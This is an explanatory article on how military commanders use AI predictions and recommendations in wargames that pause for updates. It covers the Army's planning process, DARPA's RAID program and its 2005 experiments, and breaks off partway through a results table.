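# How Military Commanders Use AI Predictions and Recommendations When a Battle Is Paused for Updates

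## Courses of action, machine advice and the paused battle

A military decision aid is software that estimates what an enemy will do, or suggests what a commander's own force should do, and leaves the decision to the commander. Armed forces test this software in wargames, where officers fight a simulated battle against live opponents. In some of these games, the battle pauses at set intervals while the software provides a new estimate of the enemy and a suggested response. The commander keeps or changes the plan, and the battle resumes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a research program on such software from 2004 to 2008, called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID). In RAID's 2005 wargames, the battle paused every 15 minutes.

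In July 2026 the US Army took COA-GPT, an experimental planner that uses generative AI, to a large exercise in California. It is meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, published by the military's media service, DVIDS. Commanders must still judge whether to believe the plans, which raises the same questions that arose with RAID: how a commander turns machine advice into a decision, how often the advice should come, who should ask for it, and when commanders trust it too much or too little.

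### The commander, the staff and the plan

A commander decides what a unit does and answers for the result. The staff, a group of officers and sergeants, gathers information, assesses the enemy and advises the commander. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) describes two estimates the staff makes about the enemy. The first covers where the enemy's mostly hidden fighters are now, what they intend and whether they are staging a deception. The second covers where those fighters will go, when they will open fire and how their strength will change.

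A course of action is a candidate plan for a military task that specifies which units do what, where and when. US Army staffs develop and compare courses of action through the seven-step Military Decision Making Process (MDMP). The Army reserves the full process for battalions (several hundred soldiers) and larger units, but a smaller example is easier to follow. Suppose a company with three platoons of about 35 soldiers each must hold four buildings in a town until evening: a clinic in the north, a police station in the south, and a school and a waterworks between them.

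1. Receipt of mission. The order arrives and the commander divides up the time. Under the rule in the U.S. Army's *The Military Decisionmaking Process* (2016), headquarters keeps at most a third of it and leaves the rest to subordinate units. If the enemy could arrive in six hours, the company commander has two hours to plan.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order demands, what it knows and what it merely assumes (say, that the enemy has about 40 fighters and no vehicles). It also begins to set the criteria on which it will later compare plans.
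3. Course of action development. One plan puts a platoon in each of three buildings and covers the waterworks by fire from the school. Another puts half a platoon in every building and keeps the third platoon in the middle as a reserve.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff plays each plan forward on a map in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. Against the plan with a reserve, the enemy might fire on the clinic to draw the reserve north and then rush the police station. The staff marks the moment at which the commander would have to commit the reserve.
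5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the plans against its criteria, for instance expected losses and how quickly help can reach any one building.
6. Course of action approval. The commander picks a plan, alters it or sends the staff back to start again.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the chosen plan up as an order and sends it to the platoons.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) lists five tests that a candidate course of action must pass before the staff spends time on it. It must be feasible with the time, space and resources at hand, acceptable in that the gain justifies the losses and risk, suitable to the commander's intent, distinguishable from the other candidates, and complete. Abandoning the waterworks would make the company's job much easier, but the plan is unsuitable because the order says to hold four buildings.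 A plan that only moves the reserve one street over is not distinguishable from the original. The handbook warns staffs against developing one good plan and surrounding it with throwaway alternatives. Ten variants of one idea from a program also fail the distinguishability test, so they count as a single option for the commander.

The handbook also tells commanders to analyze the mission separately while the staff analyzes it, to give themselves something to judge the staff's work against. Commanders who have done this can notice when advice from a staff officer or a machine looks odd, rather than having to rely on the adviser's confidence alone.

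For a division of some 12,000 soldiers, a planning team of three or four typically needs two to eight hours to turn the commander's sketches into detailed, war-gamed plans, according to Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*. The team records the result in a synchronization matrix, a chart with time periods across the top and functions such as maneuver, intelligence and supply down the side. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that staffs do better at the Army's training centers when they have drilled the process beforehand. The outcome of an experiment that compares a machine with a human staff therefore depends heavily on how well practiced that staff is.

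### Changing the plan during the fight

Between 1997 and 2001, critics complained that the military decision-making process (MDMP) was too slow, according to Ike's *Bridging the Chasm*. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq pushed the Army to respond, and doctrine updates between 2005 and 2012 added a shorter method for use during operations, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. While the MDMP looks for the best solution, the rapid process looks for a timely one that works and stays within the commander's intent. It lets leaders skip the criteria and the comparison of alternatives, according to *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a digest of the doctrine by the military publisher The Lightning Press.

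The U.S. Army's 2014 manual, as amended in 2016, describes the rapid process for choosing a new course of action. The commander describes the new course, and the staff checks that it is feasible, suitable and acceptable. They don't check whether it is distinguishable from other courses, because there is only one. The commander and staff then run what the manual calls a mental war game, asking how the enemy might respond, what they would do next, and what else the change would upset. If the answers satisfy them, they issue an order, often by voice, and battalions and higher headquarters confirm it in writing. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since superseded the manual's chapters on this process, but the process is still in use.

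Large units plan and fight at the same time. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper by trainers on large-scale combat operations, divides a division's planners into one group that runs the current fight, one that prepares the next and one that works on whatever comes after that. The third group needs about two days to complete the full military decision-making process (MDMP), and the trainers consider it unrealistic to do this daily. They also report that divisions in most exercises skip step four, war-gaming, and go straight from a concept to an order. So people tend to judge machine advice against a careful human process that divisions often don't follow.

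Before a battle, a commander chooses among several plans on equal terms, but during the battle one plan is already under way. To change it, platoons have to hear the new order, stop what they are doing and cross open ground. A recommended plan can therefore be slightly better than the current one and still not be worth adopting.

### Predictions and recommendations

A prediction is the machine's estimate of what the enemy will do over a stated period, such as "About twelve fighters will attack the police station within twenty minutes." A recommendation is the machine's suggestion of what the commander's own force should do, such as "Move the reserve to the police station now." A commander can accept the prediction and refuse the recommendation, perhaps because artillery could stop the attack without any troops having to move.

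Predictions and recommendations are linked because the enemy reacts to what one's own side does. Suppose the attackers can see the reserve. While it sits in the middle of town, the police station is their best target. If it moves south, the clinic becomes the better one. The prediction "They will attack the police station" therefore holds only if the reserve stays put. The machine has to estimate P(enemy move | own plan), the probability of each enemy move given one's own plan, rather than P(enemy move) alone.

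A program can account for the enemy's response to a plan in more than one way. It can take the commander's plan as fixed and work out the enemy's likely reactions, which is roughly what the planning tool of Kott and colleagues does before it adds friendly counteractions. Or it can treat the battle as a game and solve for both sides' moves together. The second approach is more rigorous, but it does not always yield a single forecast. Suppose the defender can send its reserve only north or south. The defender wants the reserve where the attack comes, and the attacker wants to strike where the reserve is not. For any pair of moves, one side would rather switch, so the program can give at most the odds of each move. Army staffs handle the same uncertainty by preparing for at least two enemy plans, the most likely and the most dangerous.

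Predictions are hard to grade when commanders act on them. If the machine warns of an attack on the police station, the commander may move the reserve there, and the enemy may see this and call the attack off. The prediction would then count as wrong, even though it may have been very useful to the commander.

### Blue, Red and control

"Wargame" has two meanings in this field. In step four of the MDMP, it means a staff thinking a plan through, with some of its own members playing the enemy. In an experiment, it means a contest between live opponents, which is how the word is used from here on.

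Blue is the friendly force and Red is the enemy, a convention that goes back to the Prussian army of the 1820s. Each side has its own commander and its own room or screen, and neither sees the other's map. A third group, the control cell, runs the game. In the Prussian version, an umpire moved the pieces, rolled dice for casualties and put a unit on the map only when the other side could have seen it. Software now does most of that, while the control cell sets the scenario, watches for cheating or breakdowns, and stops and starts the clock. Red's commander has to be a person trying to win, because a scripted enemy would never respond to Blue's change of plan, and such responses make prediction hard.

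A time slice is the stretch of simulated battle between two scheduled pauses. During a pause, the simulated fighters stand still while the commander reads, thinks and gives orders, which a real battle rarely allows. This helps experimenters because every commander receives the advice at the same moments, and none loses the battle just for reading slowly. However, a good result only shows what commanders can do with advice when they have time to read it. They might not look at the screen at all with a platoon under fire. The pauses also prompt commanders to reconsider plans they would otherwise have let run, since they must decide at each one whether to continue.

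### The timeline of an update

Four terms describe the timing of machine advice. The update interval is the time between one set of advice and the next. The look-ahead is how far into the future a prediction reaches. Computation time is how long the machine takes to produce an update after someone requests it. An on-demand request is a commander's request for an unscheduled update.

A hypothetical machine has an update interval of 20 minutes, a look-ahead of 30 minutes and a computation time of 4 minutes. It starts computing scheduled updates at minutes 0, 20 and 40, each time using the picture of the battle at that moment. At minute 27, the commander hears unexpected firing near the clinic and makes an on-demand request.

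| Event | Battle clock if the fight runs on | Battle clock if control stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine starts a scheduled update | 20 | 20 |
| Scheduled advice reaches the commander | 24 | 20 |
| Commander makes an on-demand request | 27 | 27 |
| Requested advice reaches the commander | 31 | 27 |
| Machine starts the next scheduled update | 40 | 40 |
| Next scheduled advice reaches the commander | 44 | 40 |
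| Requested prediction runs out | 57 | 57 |

In both columns, the request brings new advice 13 minutes sooner than the schedule would have. The columns differ in how much of a prediction's look-ahead remains when the advice can be used. When the fight continues without a pause, the advice the commander has just before minute 24 is based on the picture from minute 0. That picture is 24 minutes old, the interval plus the computation time, so only 6 of the prediction's 30 minutes of look-ahead remain. If orders take 5 minutes to get a platoon moving, one minute of look-ahead remains when it sets off.

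For a commander in a running battle to always have a usable prediction, the look-ahead must generally be longer than the sum of the update interval, the computation time, and the time needed to decide and move. Stopping the clock removes computation and decision time from that sum, though the platoon still needs its 5 minutes to move. A machine too slow for real combat can therefore do well in a paused wargame. Shortening the update interval helps prevent stale advice, and so does a longer look-ahead if predictions that far out are still accurate enough to use.

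### Awareness, over-reliance and under-use

Advice is meant to improve what a commander knows, usually called situation awareness. Kott and colleagues adopt the three-level model of Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher. At Level 1, perception, the commander learns that three men are on a roof near the police station. At Level 2, comprehension, the commander realizes that they are spotters for an attack. At Level 3, projection, the commander expects the attack to come from the market in about ten minutes. A commander can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by seeing the men but taking them for residents. A machine prediction supplies Level 3, but the commander may still lack the other two, and without them it is hard to notice when the prediction has gone wrong. More information can make matters worse, because people can absorb only so much in a given time.

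Over-reliance means following wrong machine advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The first is an error of commission, as when the machine recommends sending the reserve south, the commander sends it, and the enemy attacks the clinic instead. The second is an error of omission, as when a sentry at the clinic reports men gathering in an alley, but the machine's screen shows nothing there, so the commander leaves the reserve where it is. Errors of omission are harder to spot because there is no bad order to point to afterwards.

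Under-use is ignoring or rejecting machine advice that is right. After going to the police station for two false alarms, the commander stays put at the third warning, which is real. Staying put would have been sensible if the third warning had also been false, so a remedy for over-reliance can worsen under-use, and vice versa. Telling commanders to be more skeptical, for example, may only replace one error with the other. They need a way to tell whether a particular piece of advice is good.

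These definitions depend on whether the advice was right, not on whether the commander acted reasonably. Following a machine that is right nine times in ten is sensible, but following it the tenth time still counts as over-reliance. A bad decision that matches bad advice also doesn't prove that the advice caused it, because the commander might have sent the reserve south anyway. To tell whether the advice caused the decision, an experimenter needs to know what the same commander, or a comparable one, would have done without the machine.

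## How the RAID system predicted the enemy and recommended moves

DARPA designed RAID for one kind of fight, in which a company of Blue infantry with a few armored vehicles meets irregular fighters in a city. Planning software of the early 2000s could fill in the details of a plan that a person had sketched, but it could not allow for an enemy's fear, anger or tricks, according to *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* (Kott and Ownby, 2005). Kott managed the RAID program, whose contractors built two modules. The adversarial reasoning module predicted Red's actions and recommended moves for Blue, and the deception reasoning module looked for feints and hidden units.

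### Inputs

Some of RAID's inputs stayed fixed throughout a battle. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes a three-dimensional terrain model that included floors, doors and windows. Weapon models held each weapon's range and its chances of killing or damaging a target, and vehicle models held speeds and weak points. In the 2005 games, Red's rocket-propelled grenades could damage Blue's Stryker armored vehicles, but its rifles could not. Another model covered tactics, such as how a force that cares more about safety than speed would move.

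Other inputs changed as the fight went on. RAID read the position, strength and movement of units on both sides from the Army's battle simulation, and it took the Blue commander's priorities and key objectives as guidance. In 2005 the data on Red was complete and accurate, which no real commander could expect. In later games Blue started with information on only about a fifth to a quarter of the Red force.

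RAID accepted only data in a fixed, machine-readable format, so it could not directly use a radio call or a typed report. If a sentry at the clinic radioed that men were gathering in an alley, someone would have had to code the warning as a unit at a location before RAID could use it.

### Ghosts with fear and anger

One half of the adversarial reasoning module estimated each Red team's mood and goals. It used a Bayesian belief network, a set of linked quantities in which evidence about one changes the odds on the others. Suppose the network starts with a 60% chance that a Red team means to attack the police station and a 40% chance that it means to defend the building it is in. A Blue patrol then passes and the team stays put. If an attacker would stay put 20% of the time and a defender 80%, the chance that the team is defending rises to

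0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.

Knowing a team's goal is not enough to predict where it will be in 20 minutes, because fear, gunfire and other units can change its route. The program therefore ran a fast simulation using "ghosts", software copies of each unit with varied personalities. *Real-Time Agent Characterization and Prediction*, by Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues, describes each ghost as having seven desires, such as surviving or avoiding detection, and two dispositions, irritability and cowardice. The dispositions set how strongly gunfire or casualties would make it angry or afraid. Anger made a ghost more likely to move, shoot and expose itself, while fear made it less likely to do so.

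Ghosts found their way by "digital pheromones", numbers on a map grid that work like ants' scent trails. Living soldiers, casualties, weapons fire, cover and roads each left their own trail, and a ghost's personality determined whether it moved toward or away from each one. The likely goals from the belief network also attracted ghosts.

The program started ghosts at a point 30 minutes in the past, ran them forward through the recorded battle to the present, and compared their positions with that of the real unit. For example, if a Red team was 300 meters from the police station half an hour ago, has since come under fire, and is now 340 meters away, the program would check how close each ghost ended up to the team's current position.

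| | Irritability | Cowardice | Distance from the station now | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 m | 280 m |
| Ghost B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 250 m | 90 m |
| Ghost C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 360 m | 20 m |

Ghost C fits best, so the program treats the real team as timid. It also breeds new ghosts from the best ones and sends them back 30 minutes for another round of fitting. Ghosts based on C continue into the simulated future, and if they keep backing away from the station, the program predicts that the real team will too. When the future ghosts take different paths, the program treats the path that the pheromones guided most strongly at each step as the most likely.

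To judge a team's mood, the program subtracted cowardice from irritability for each of the best ghosts (Ghost C scores −0.5) and kept a running average, weighted toward recent minutes. It labeled the team cowardly if the average was below −0.25 and aggressive if it was above +0.25.

To test these labels, a Red operator secretly played some units as cowardly and others as aggressive. Over 16 runs, the program correctly labeled 68% of the cowardly units but only 5% of the aggressive ones, which tended to die before the program could determine their personality from their ghosts. A commander could therefore put some trust in a "cowardly" label, but the lack of an "aggressive" label was almost no evidence that a unit wasn't aggressive.

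Parunak and colleagues also acknowledge that different states of mind can produce the same behavior. A team that sits still in a building may be frightened or waiting in ambush. Both explanations fit the team's behavior over the past half hour, and both lead to the same forecast until a Blue squad enters the building.

### Linguistic Geometry

The other half of the module assumed that both sides would play well. It used Linguistic Geometry, a game-solving method that grew out of chess. The mathematician Boris Stilman began the work in Moscow in 1972, on a project led by the former world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik, according to *Linguistic Geometry Tools*, a brochure from Stilman's company, STILMAN Advanced Strategies. The project tried to capture how strong players solve chess problems while examining very few lines of play.

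Linguistic Geometry starts from a goal and builds only the sequences of moves relevant to it, whereas an exhaustive search tries every move, every reply and every reply to that. In Botvinnik's version, as the Chess Programming Wiki describes it, a main path leads to the goal, enemy paths could block it in time, and supporting paths could deal with the blockers. The method discards any line of play that cannot reach its goal in time.

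Suppose Blue wants to get its reserve from the school to the police station before a Red assault team arrives in eight minutes.

1. The program finds routes for the reserve. A back lane takes nine minutes, so the program drops it. The main street takes six minutes and passes through the market at minute three.
2. It looks for Red units that could interfere. A machine-gun team two minutes from the market could be waiting when the reserve gets there. A second team is five minutes away and would arrive too late, so the program drops it.
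3. It looks for Blue units that could deal with the machine gun. One Stryker can reach a corner overlooking the market in a minute. Another needs ten minutes, so the program drops it.
4. It works out Red's reply. With a Stryker on the corner, the machine-gun team would be cut down on its way to the market, so its best move is to stay indoors.

The reserve takes the main street, the Stryker covers the market and the machine-gun team stays where it is. These moves form a cluster. The program builds clusters for other units and goals in the same way, then searches for the best combination. An exhaustive search of even this small example, with six units each choosing among four moves a minute for eight minutes, would have to cover 4^48 sequences, or about 8 × 10^28.

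Kott and Ownby put the size of RAID's first-phase problem at more than 10^8,000, against about 10^32 for chess. Their chess figure is low, since Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games. Even that is tiny beside 10^8,000, so RAID could not search every possibility.

The program makes this saving by discarding moves, but a commander then never sees them. STILMAN Advanced Strategies says its founder proved that the method finds optimal strategies for several classes of game. For wider classes, the company says only that this proof suggests the strategies are optimal or close to it.

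The program reused paths it had already built so that it could look further ahead without much more computing. *LG-PACKAGE: New Frontier* (Stilman, Yakhnis, Umanskiy and colleagues, 2010) compares these paths to rail tracks. Units keep moving along them until a firefight, the discovery of new enemies or another event forces a choice. The program builds new paths for the affected units only at that point. It could work out a long plan in one to three minutes, while the standard method took 30 to 60 seconds for a single move. The company tested the main ideas during RAID.

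Army staffs prepare for the enemy's most dangerous plan and its most likely one. In the module, Linguistic Geometry looked for the first and the ghosts looked for the second. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, argue that software needs to look for both because fear, habit and training can lead a real enemy away from its best move. Ownby and Kott's 2006 account does not explain what the software did when Linguistic Geometry and the ghosts disagreed. That mattered because, in later games, the ghosts located Red units more accurately in all but two missions.

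### Feints and hidden units

Red can make a forecast wrong by showing Blue something false. The deception reasoning module therefore estimated what Red would have to give up to carry out a deception and how much it would gain if the deception worked.

Suppose a Red team walks toward the clinic in plain view. If Blue sends its reserve north in response, Red's attack on the police station gains 10 points. Red loses 3 points from the walk because the team comes under fire and can't help with the attack. If Blue has a 50% chance of being fooled, a feint is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 points to Red, which is a reason for the module to flag one. But suppose Red believes a Blue drone can see its main force in the south. The chance of fooling Blue drops to 20%, and the feint is worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 point. The move toward the clinic is then more likely to be a real attack.

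The module also gave extra weight to the possibilities that would hurt Blue most. For example, the evidence might make a real attack on the clinic 80% likely. If Blue sends the reserve north and the move is a feint, Blue loses 10 points at the police station. If Blue holds the reserve back and the attack is real, it loses only 2, because a platoon already guards the clinic. Sending the reserve has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Holding it back is therefore the better choice, even though the attack is probably real. Kott and Ownby report that this risk-sensitive approach beat standard estimation methods in preliminary tests. It should also produce more false alarms, because it gives unlikely threats more weight.

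All of this depends on how many points each side would assign to each outcome. The developers started with rules of thumb from military experts and planned to refine them with machine learning. Red and Blue had separate scales, because losing a fighter or a building may matter far more to one side than to the other.

In the 2005 games, both sides could see every unit, so the module only had to detect feints. In later games, it also estimated where unseen Red units were and passed those positions to the adversarial reasoning module. Any mistake about a hidden unit could then distort both the predictions and the recommendations.

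### Why the software also advised Blue

RAID's main purpose was to predict Red's moves. But Red's best move depends on Blue's, as the machine-gun team in the market shows, so the software had to work out both. Ownby and Kott call the resulting Blue moves "assumptions or recommendations" and regard the ability to advise Blue as a useful by-product.

If a commander rejected a recommendation, the prediction that came with it might no longer hold, and the commander would need to enter the new plan and ask for another update. RAID's designers meant it to accept a commander's own plan and estimate of the enemy, but to make its own assumptions if the commander had no time to enter either.

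RAID's recommendation is the best response to an enemy who chooses moves well, so it may be too cautious against one who is frightened or disorganized.

### What the commander saw

The commander could request an update with a single click, according to Kott and Milks (2016) in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*. On the map, red lines showed where RAID predicted enemy teams would go, blue lines showed the moves it recommended, and shaded zones marked likely firefights. The commander could also play the forecast as a two- or three-dimensional animation to see which moves had to happen at the same time. The three-dimensional version showed fighters on upper floors and rooftops and helped commanders see who would have a clear line of fire.

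Alerts marked suspected feints and labeled individual Red teams with a mood, a goal or a type, such as "demoralized", "defend in place" or "foreign fighter". Parts of the software ran continuously, so an alert could appear between updates.

Kott and Ownby had planned for RAID to show several possible enemy courses of action in order of likelihood, with short notes and an explanation of what each assumed about Blue. They also wanted estimates of deception to include likelihoods and links to the evidence. Ownby and Kott say the software produced a most likely and a most dangerous prediction, each with its own likelihood, but their description of the screen mentions only the lines, the firefight zones and the alerts, not likelihoods or alternatives.

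The software also narrowed its forecasts before displaying them. Each long plan from Linguistic Geometry followed only one branch of events, although a user could change the inputs and run it again. The ghost program picked one future out of many and forecast a single path, whether the ghosts all ended up on the same street or scattered across town. A commander who wanted to know how far to trust the latest prediction could do little more than check how the previous one had turned out.

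The 2010 version of the software kept a certainty value for each enemy unit it had spotted. The value fell as the sighting aged, and fell quickly if a sensor checked the spot and found nothing. It measured the certainty of the unit's present position, not of its predicted next move.

### Targets for each phase

DARPA planned three one-year phases, each with a bigger and more realistic battle. In every phase, a small staff with RAID had to score at least as well as a larger staff without it.

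| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | At least 30 minutes | At least 60 minutes | At least 5 hours |
| Computation time | Within 300 seconds | Within 120 seconds | Within 30 seconds |
| Size of the problem | Over 10^8,000 | Over 10^20,000 | Over 10^50,000 |
| Blue's information on Red | Complete | What its troops see | What its troops, ground sensors and drones see |
| Red's deceptions | Feints | Hiding and moving by stealth | Decoys and diversions by civilians |

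At the Phase 1 limits, each second of computing had to produce six seconds of forecast, and by Phase 3 it had to produce 600 seconds for a much more complicated battle.

In Phase 1, an update took 120 seconds on average and 300 at most. Control often paused the simulation. Without pauses, and with updates every 15 minutes, the delay could have left a commander with as little as 10 minutes of the 30-minute look-ahead.

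According to STILMAN Advanced Strategies, DARPA turned RAID's planned third phase into a transfer of the technology to the Army. By 2010 the company's software could plan 250 moves ahead, or a little over four hours at one minute per move. That was close to the five-hour target, but the calculation took one to three minutes, longer than the 30-second target.

### LG-RAID

Kott and Milks report that the Army tried RAID with live troops and began adopting it for FBCB2, the command system in its vehicles. The Army also planned to test the technology in an experimental version of DCGS-A, its intelligence system. In 2010, Stilman and colleagues listed both programs among the most active users of their software.

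LG-RAID, the version that lasted, runs on Linguistic Geometry. Stevens, Eifert and colleagues (2015), in *Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance*, describe it as a lightweight tool for planning courses of action and do not mention ghosts or inferred emotions. A planner enters Blue's units, equipment and ammunition, anything known about the enemy (Red), and a table of what each unit should do in each phase of the mission. LG-RAID then simulates both sides and animates the result. The planner can change the plan and run it again to see how Red might respond. A later project, recorded in SBIR's *LG-RAID technology for Interactive 4D Overlay Tool for Joint Mission Planning System*, aimed to animate routes and risks for land, sea, air and space planners.

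LG-RAID can also update its analysis during a mission, using position reports and sightings of the enemy. In a field exercise at Fort Dix, New Jersey, it ran at the command post and in the commander's vehicle, and sent its results to small-unit leaders' handheld devices. When soldiers came near a place where LG-RAID expected an enemy, their leader's device gave a warning without anyone requesting an update. The leader could tap the warning to see the expected enemy position on a map, along with a recommended response.

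## The 2005 RAID wargames: advice at a pause every 15 minutes

DARPA tested the first version of RAID in two series of wargames, in April and July 2005. Ownby and Kott write that the same commander fought each battle twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of four. The experimenters compared the scores of the two battles, and also compared the software's forecasts with the staff's.

### Two versions of each battle

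The staff had two experts in operations and two in intelligence. They gave the commander the same kinds of advice as RAID and shared it on an electronic whiteboard. A company commander in real urban combat has no such staff, but Ownby and Kott included one so they could compare human forecasts with RAID's.

Kott and Milks explain that they needed to compare the software with a human staff because its error in locating Red's teams depends partly on how cunning Red is. An average error of 100 meters could be excellent against a cunning enemy and poor against a clumsy one. If a staff with the same reports about the same enemy is off by 200 meters, Red's cunning has affected both errors, so comparing them is a fairer test of the software than looking at its error alone.

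Blue had five Strykers and 18 four-person infantry teams, grouped into three platoons. Red had 20 three-person teams, which moved slightly faster because they were assumed to know the city. Each game took place in one square kilometer of a simulated city, for which Kott and Ownby planned to use digital data on Baku, Azerbaijan. Blue's mission was to attack, defend or withdraw. Some games combined two missions, such as rescuing a downed aircrew and then getting everyone to a rally point.

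In one defensive battle, Blue had to protect four buildings, and some Red teams started closer to them than Blue's troops did. The score depended heavily on how fast Blue reached the buildings and how little fire they took. Red sometimes attacked all four and sometimes only one or two. Blue's commander usually tried to cover all of them but occasionally gave one up to protect the others better.

The commander gave orders to four operators, one for each platoon and one for the Strykers. The operators moved the units, and the simulation determined who could see whom, who fired and which shots hit. A commander's success therefore depended mainly on where the teams were and when they got there, which is what RAID forecast.

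To keep the two games of a pair comparable, Ownby and Kott held them several days apart, with RAID first in some pairs and the staff first in others. They also did not tell the commander whether a game was the first or the second of its pair. Interviews afterwards confirmed that Red's commander and four operators could not tell whether they faced RAID or a staff. The Blue commander did know, which no design could have prevented.

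Pairing removes much of the effect of a commander's skill and of the starting positions, but not the effect of Red being free to choose its plan. If Red rushes the police station in one game and attacks all four buildings in the other, Blue's two scores will differ for reasons unrelated to RAID.

Ownby and Kott let both sides see every unit, partly to make the problem easier for immature software and partly to show that perfect information does not guarantee victory. Kott and Ownby's slides list other simplifications for Phase I, including instant communications, immediate evacuation of the wounded and continuous resupply. Because communications were instant, every team heard of a change of plan at once. In a real fight, some teams would have kept following the old plan for a while, so changing the plan was less disruptive in these games than it would be in combat.

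### From minute 30 to minute 45

A battle of two hours on the simulated clock had seven scheduled pauses. The time slice that began at minute 30 would have gone like this:

1. Control pauses the battle.
2. RAID reads the positions of all units and computes a forecast for minutes 30 to 60, along with recommended moves for Blue.
3. The commander studies the forecast. Suppose it shows four Red teams reaching the police station by minute 42, and RAID recommends sending a platoon there from the school. The commander decides whether and how to change the current plan.
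4. The commander gives the orders, and the operators enter them.
5. Control restarts the battle. Until minute 45, the commander can change the orders or ask for another update, and RAID can show an alert about a feint or a team's mood.

When control pauses the battle again at minute 45, the forecast from minute 30 still covers the next 15 minutes. The commander therefore always receives a new forecast before the previous one ends.

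The overlap also lets the commander check the software. Suppose the minute-30 forecast put a Red team at the clinic at minute 60, but the minute-45 forecast puts the same team at the waterworks. Either Red has changed direction or the first forecast was wrong, so the commander has reason to be careful about that team.

Ownby and Kott do not report how often commanders requested updates on demand. One extra request in every 15-minute slice would have doubled the number of updates, so commanders may have received advice more often than scheduled.

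Ownby and Kott describe the pauses as a feature of the Phase I games in general, so the staff probably had them too. If so, the pauses may have helped the staff more than they helped the software, because four people need time to discuss and redraw the expected positions of 20 enemy teams. RAID's advantage might then have been larger in a battle without pauses, if the commander had time to look at the screen.

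### The "cowardly" fireteam on the flank

In one game, RAID labeled a Red fireteam on Blue's flank "cowardly". A commander advancing past an enemy team would normally consider leaving some troops to guard against it. Because of the label, the Blue commander decided not to reinforce the flank and kept the whole force moving toward the objective. The Red team never attacked.

The commander still had to work out whether the label should change the decision. Suppose Blue would lose 10 points in an attack on an unguarded flank, and 2 points from the time spent guarding it. Guarding is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 20%. A commander who puts the chance at 40% expects to lose 4 points by leaving the flank open, and so should guard it. If the label lowers the estimate to 10%, the expected loss is only 1 point, so the commander should press on. If the label lowers it only to 30%, the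 commander should still guard the flank.

The commander could also see every Red unit on the map. If the fireteam had started toward the flank, Blue would have seen it move, perhaps early enough to respond. Trusting the same label would have been much riskier against an enemy who could disappear between buildings.

The label may have been wrong even though the team did not attack. Red's commander may have wanted the team to hold its building, or may have had no interest in the flank. If a Red operator was playing the team as cowardly for the experiment, the software recognized acted behavior, and frightened people in a real battle may behave less consistently. Ownby and Kott describe no case in which a label misled a commander, and they do not count the decisions that labels influenced. One success shows that a prediction can free troops for another task, but a commander would also need to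 know about the failures to judge how much to rely on the next label.

### Moods, feints and movements

In July, the experimenters asked the staff to report demoralized Red teams as soon as they noticed them. The staff and RAID generally identified the same teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner. Because the game paused every 15 minutes, a commander with RAID could often have used the information one pause earlier.

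Parunak and colleagues, who built the mood detector, describe 11 games in which Red played two teams as cowards each time. Human observers identified 13 of these 22 teams. The software missed one of those 13. Its clear advantage was that it worked much faster, which fits the comparison with the staff in July.

RAID did little better than the staff at spotting feints. Red attempted nine across the two experiments, of which RAID identified four and the staff three, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledge is not statistically significant. RAID's five misses matter more to a commander than its small gain over the staff, because anyone who took the absence of an alert to mean that an attack was real would have fallen for more than half of Red's feints. Ownby and Kott do not report the number of false alarms, which also matters because a program that labeled every move a feint would have caught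 all nine.

RAID's biggest advantage was predicting movement. On average, the staff's forecasts of where Red's teams would be were about twice as far off as RAID's. In some games, RAID's forecasts were within one building of the actual position for 19 of the 20 teams, so a typical mistake was to predict that a team would pass a building on the left when it passed on the right. Both the staff's and RAID's forecasts improved as the battle went on and Red's destinations became clearer.

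Some of the staff's error may have come from how their forecasts were recorded. Kott and Milks explain that RAID's estimates went straight into the experiment's log, while the staff had to work out their own and enter them on a form in the middle of a battle. The experimenters supplied a computer tool to speed this up. Even so, a staff officer who noticed a Red team changing direction might have told the commander before updating the form, so the commander may have had better information than the log shows.

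Forgetting and distraction probably explain part of the gap too. In interviews after the games, participants credited RAID with keeping track of every fireteam rather than focusing on single events. In a 2015 retrospective on the whole program, Kott and colleagues add that staffs often settled on a familiar pattern and then discounted evidence against it. For instance, a staff that had seen Red ambush Blue in the market might expect another ambush there and dismiss three teams walking toward the clinic as a diversion.

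They also found that staffs whose members conferred more tended to have a less accurate picture of the enemy. They suggest that conferring used up attention, but staffs could also have conferred more because the battle was confusing.

### Eleven wins in eighteen pairs

The experimenters scored each game on Blue's progress toward its objective, Red's losses, Blue's losses and harm to civilians. They adjusted the weights for each type of mission and had military experts review the weights. RAID scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs. Kott and Ownby's slides give the results of the nine pairs from April.

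| Pair | With RAID | With staff | RAID's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.91 | 69.76 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 78.34 | 75.07 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 84.66 | 86.81 | −2.15 |
| 4 | 74.22 | 78.11 | −3.89 |
| 5 | 83.04 | 73.35 | 9.69 |
| 6 | 80.25 | 81.41 | −1.16 |
| 7 | 94.83 | 82.93 | 11.90 |
| 8 | 89.31 | 85.92 | 3.39 |
| 9 | 81.09 | 79.30 | 1.79 |

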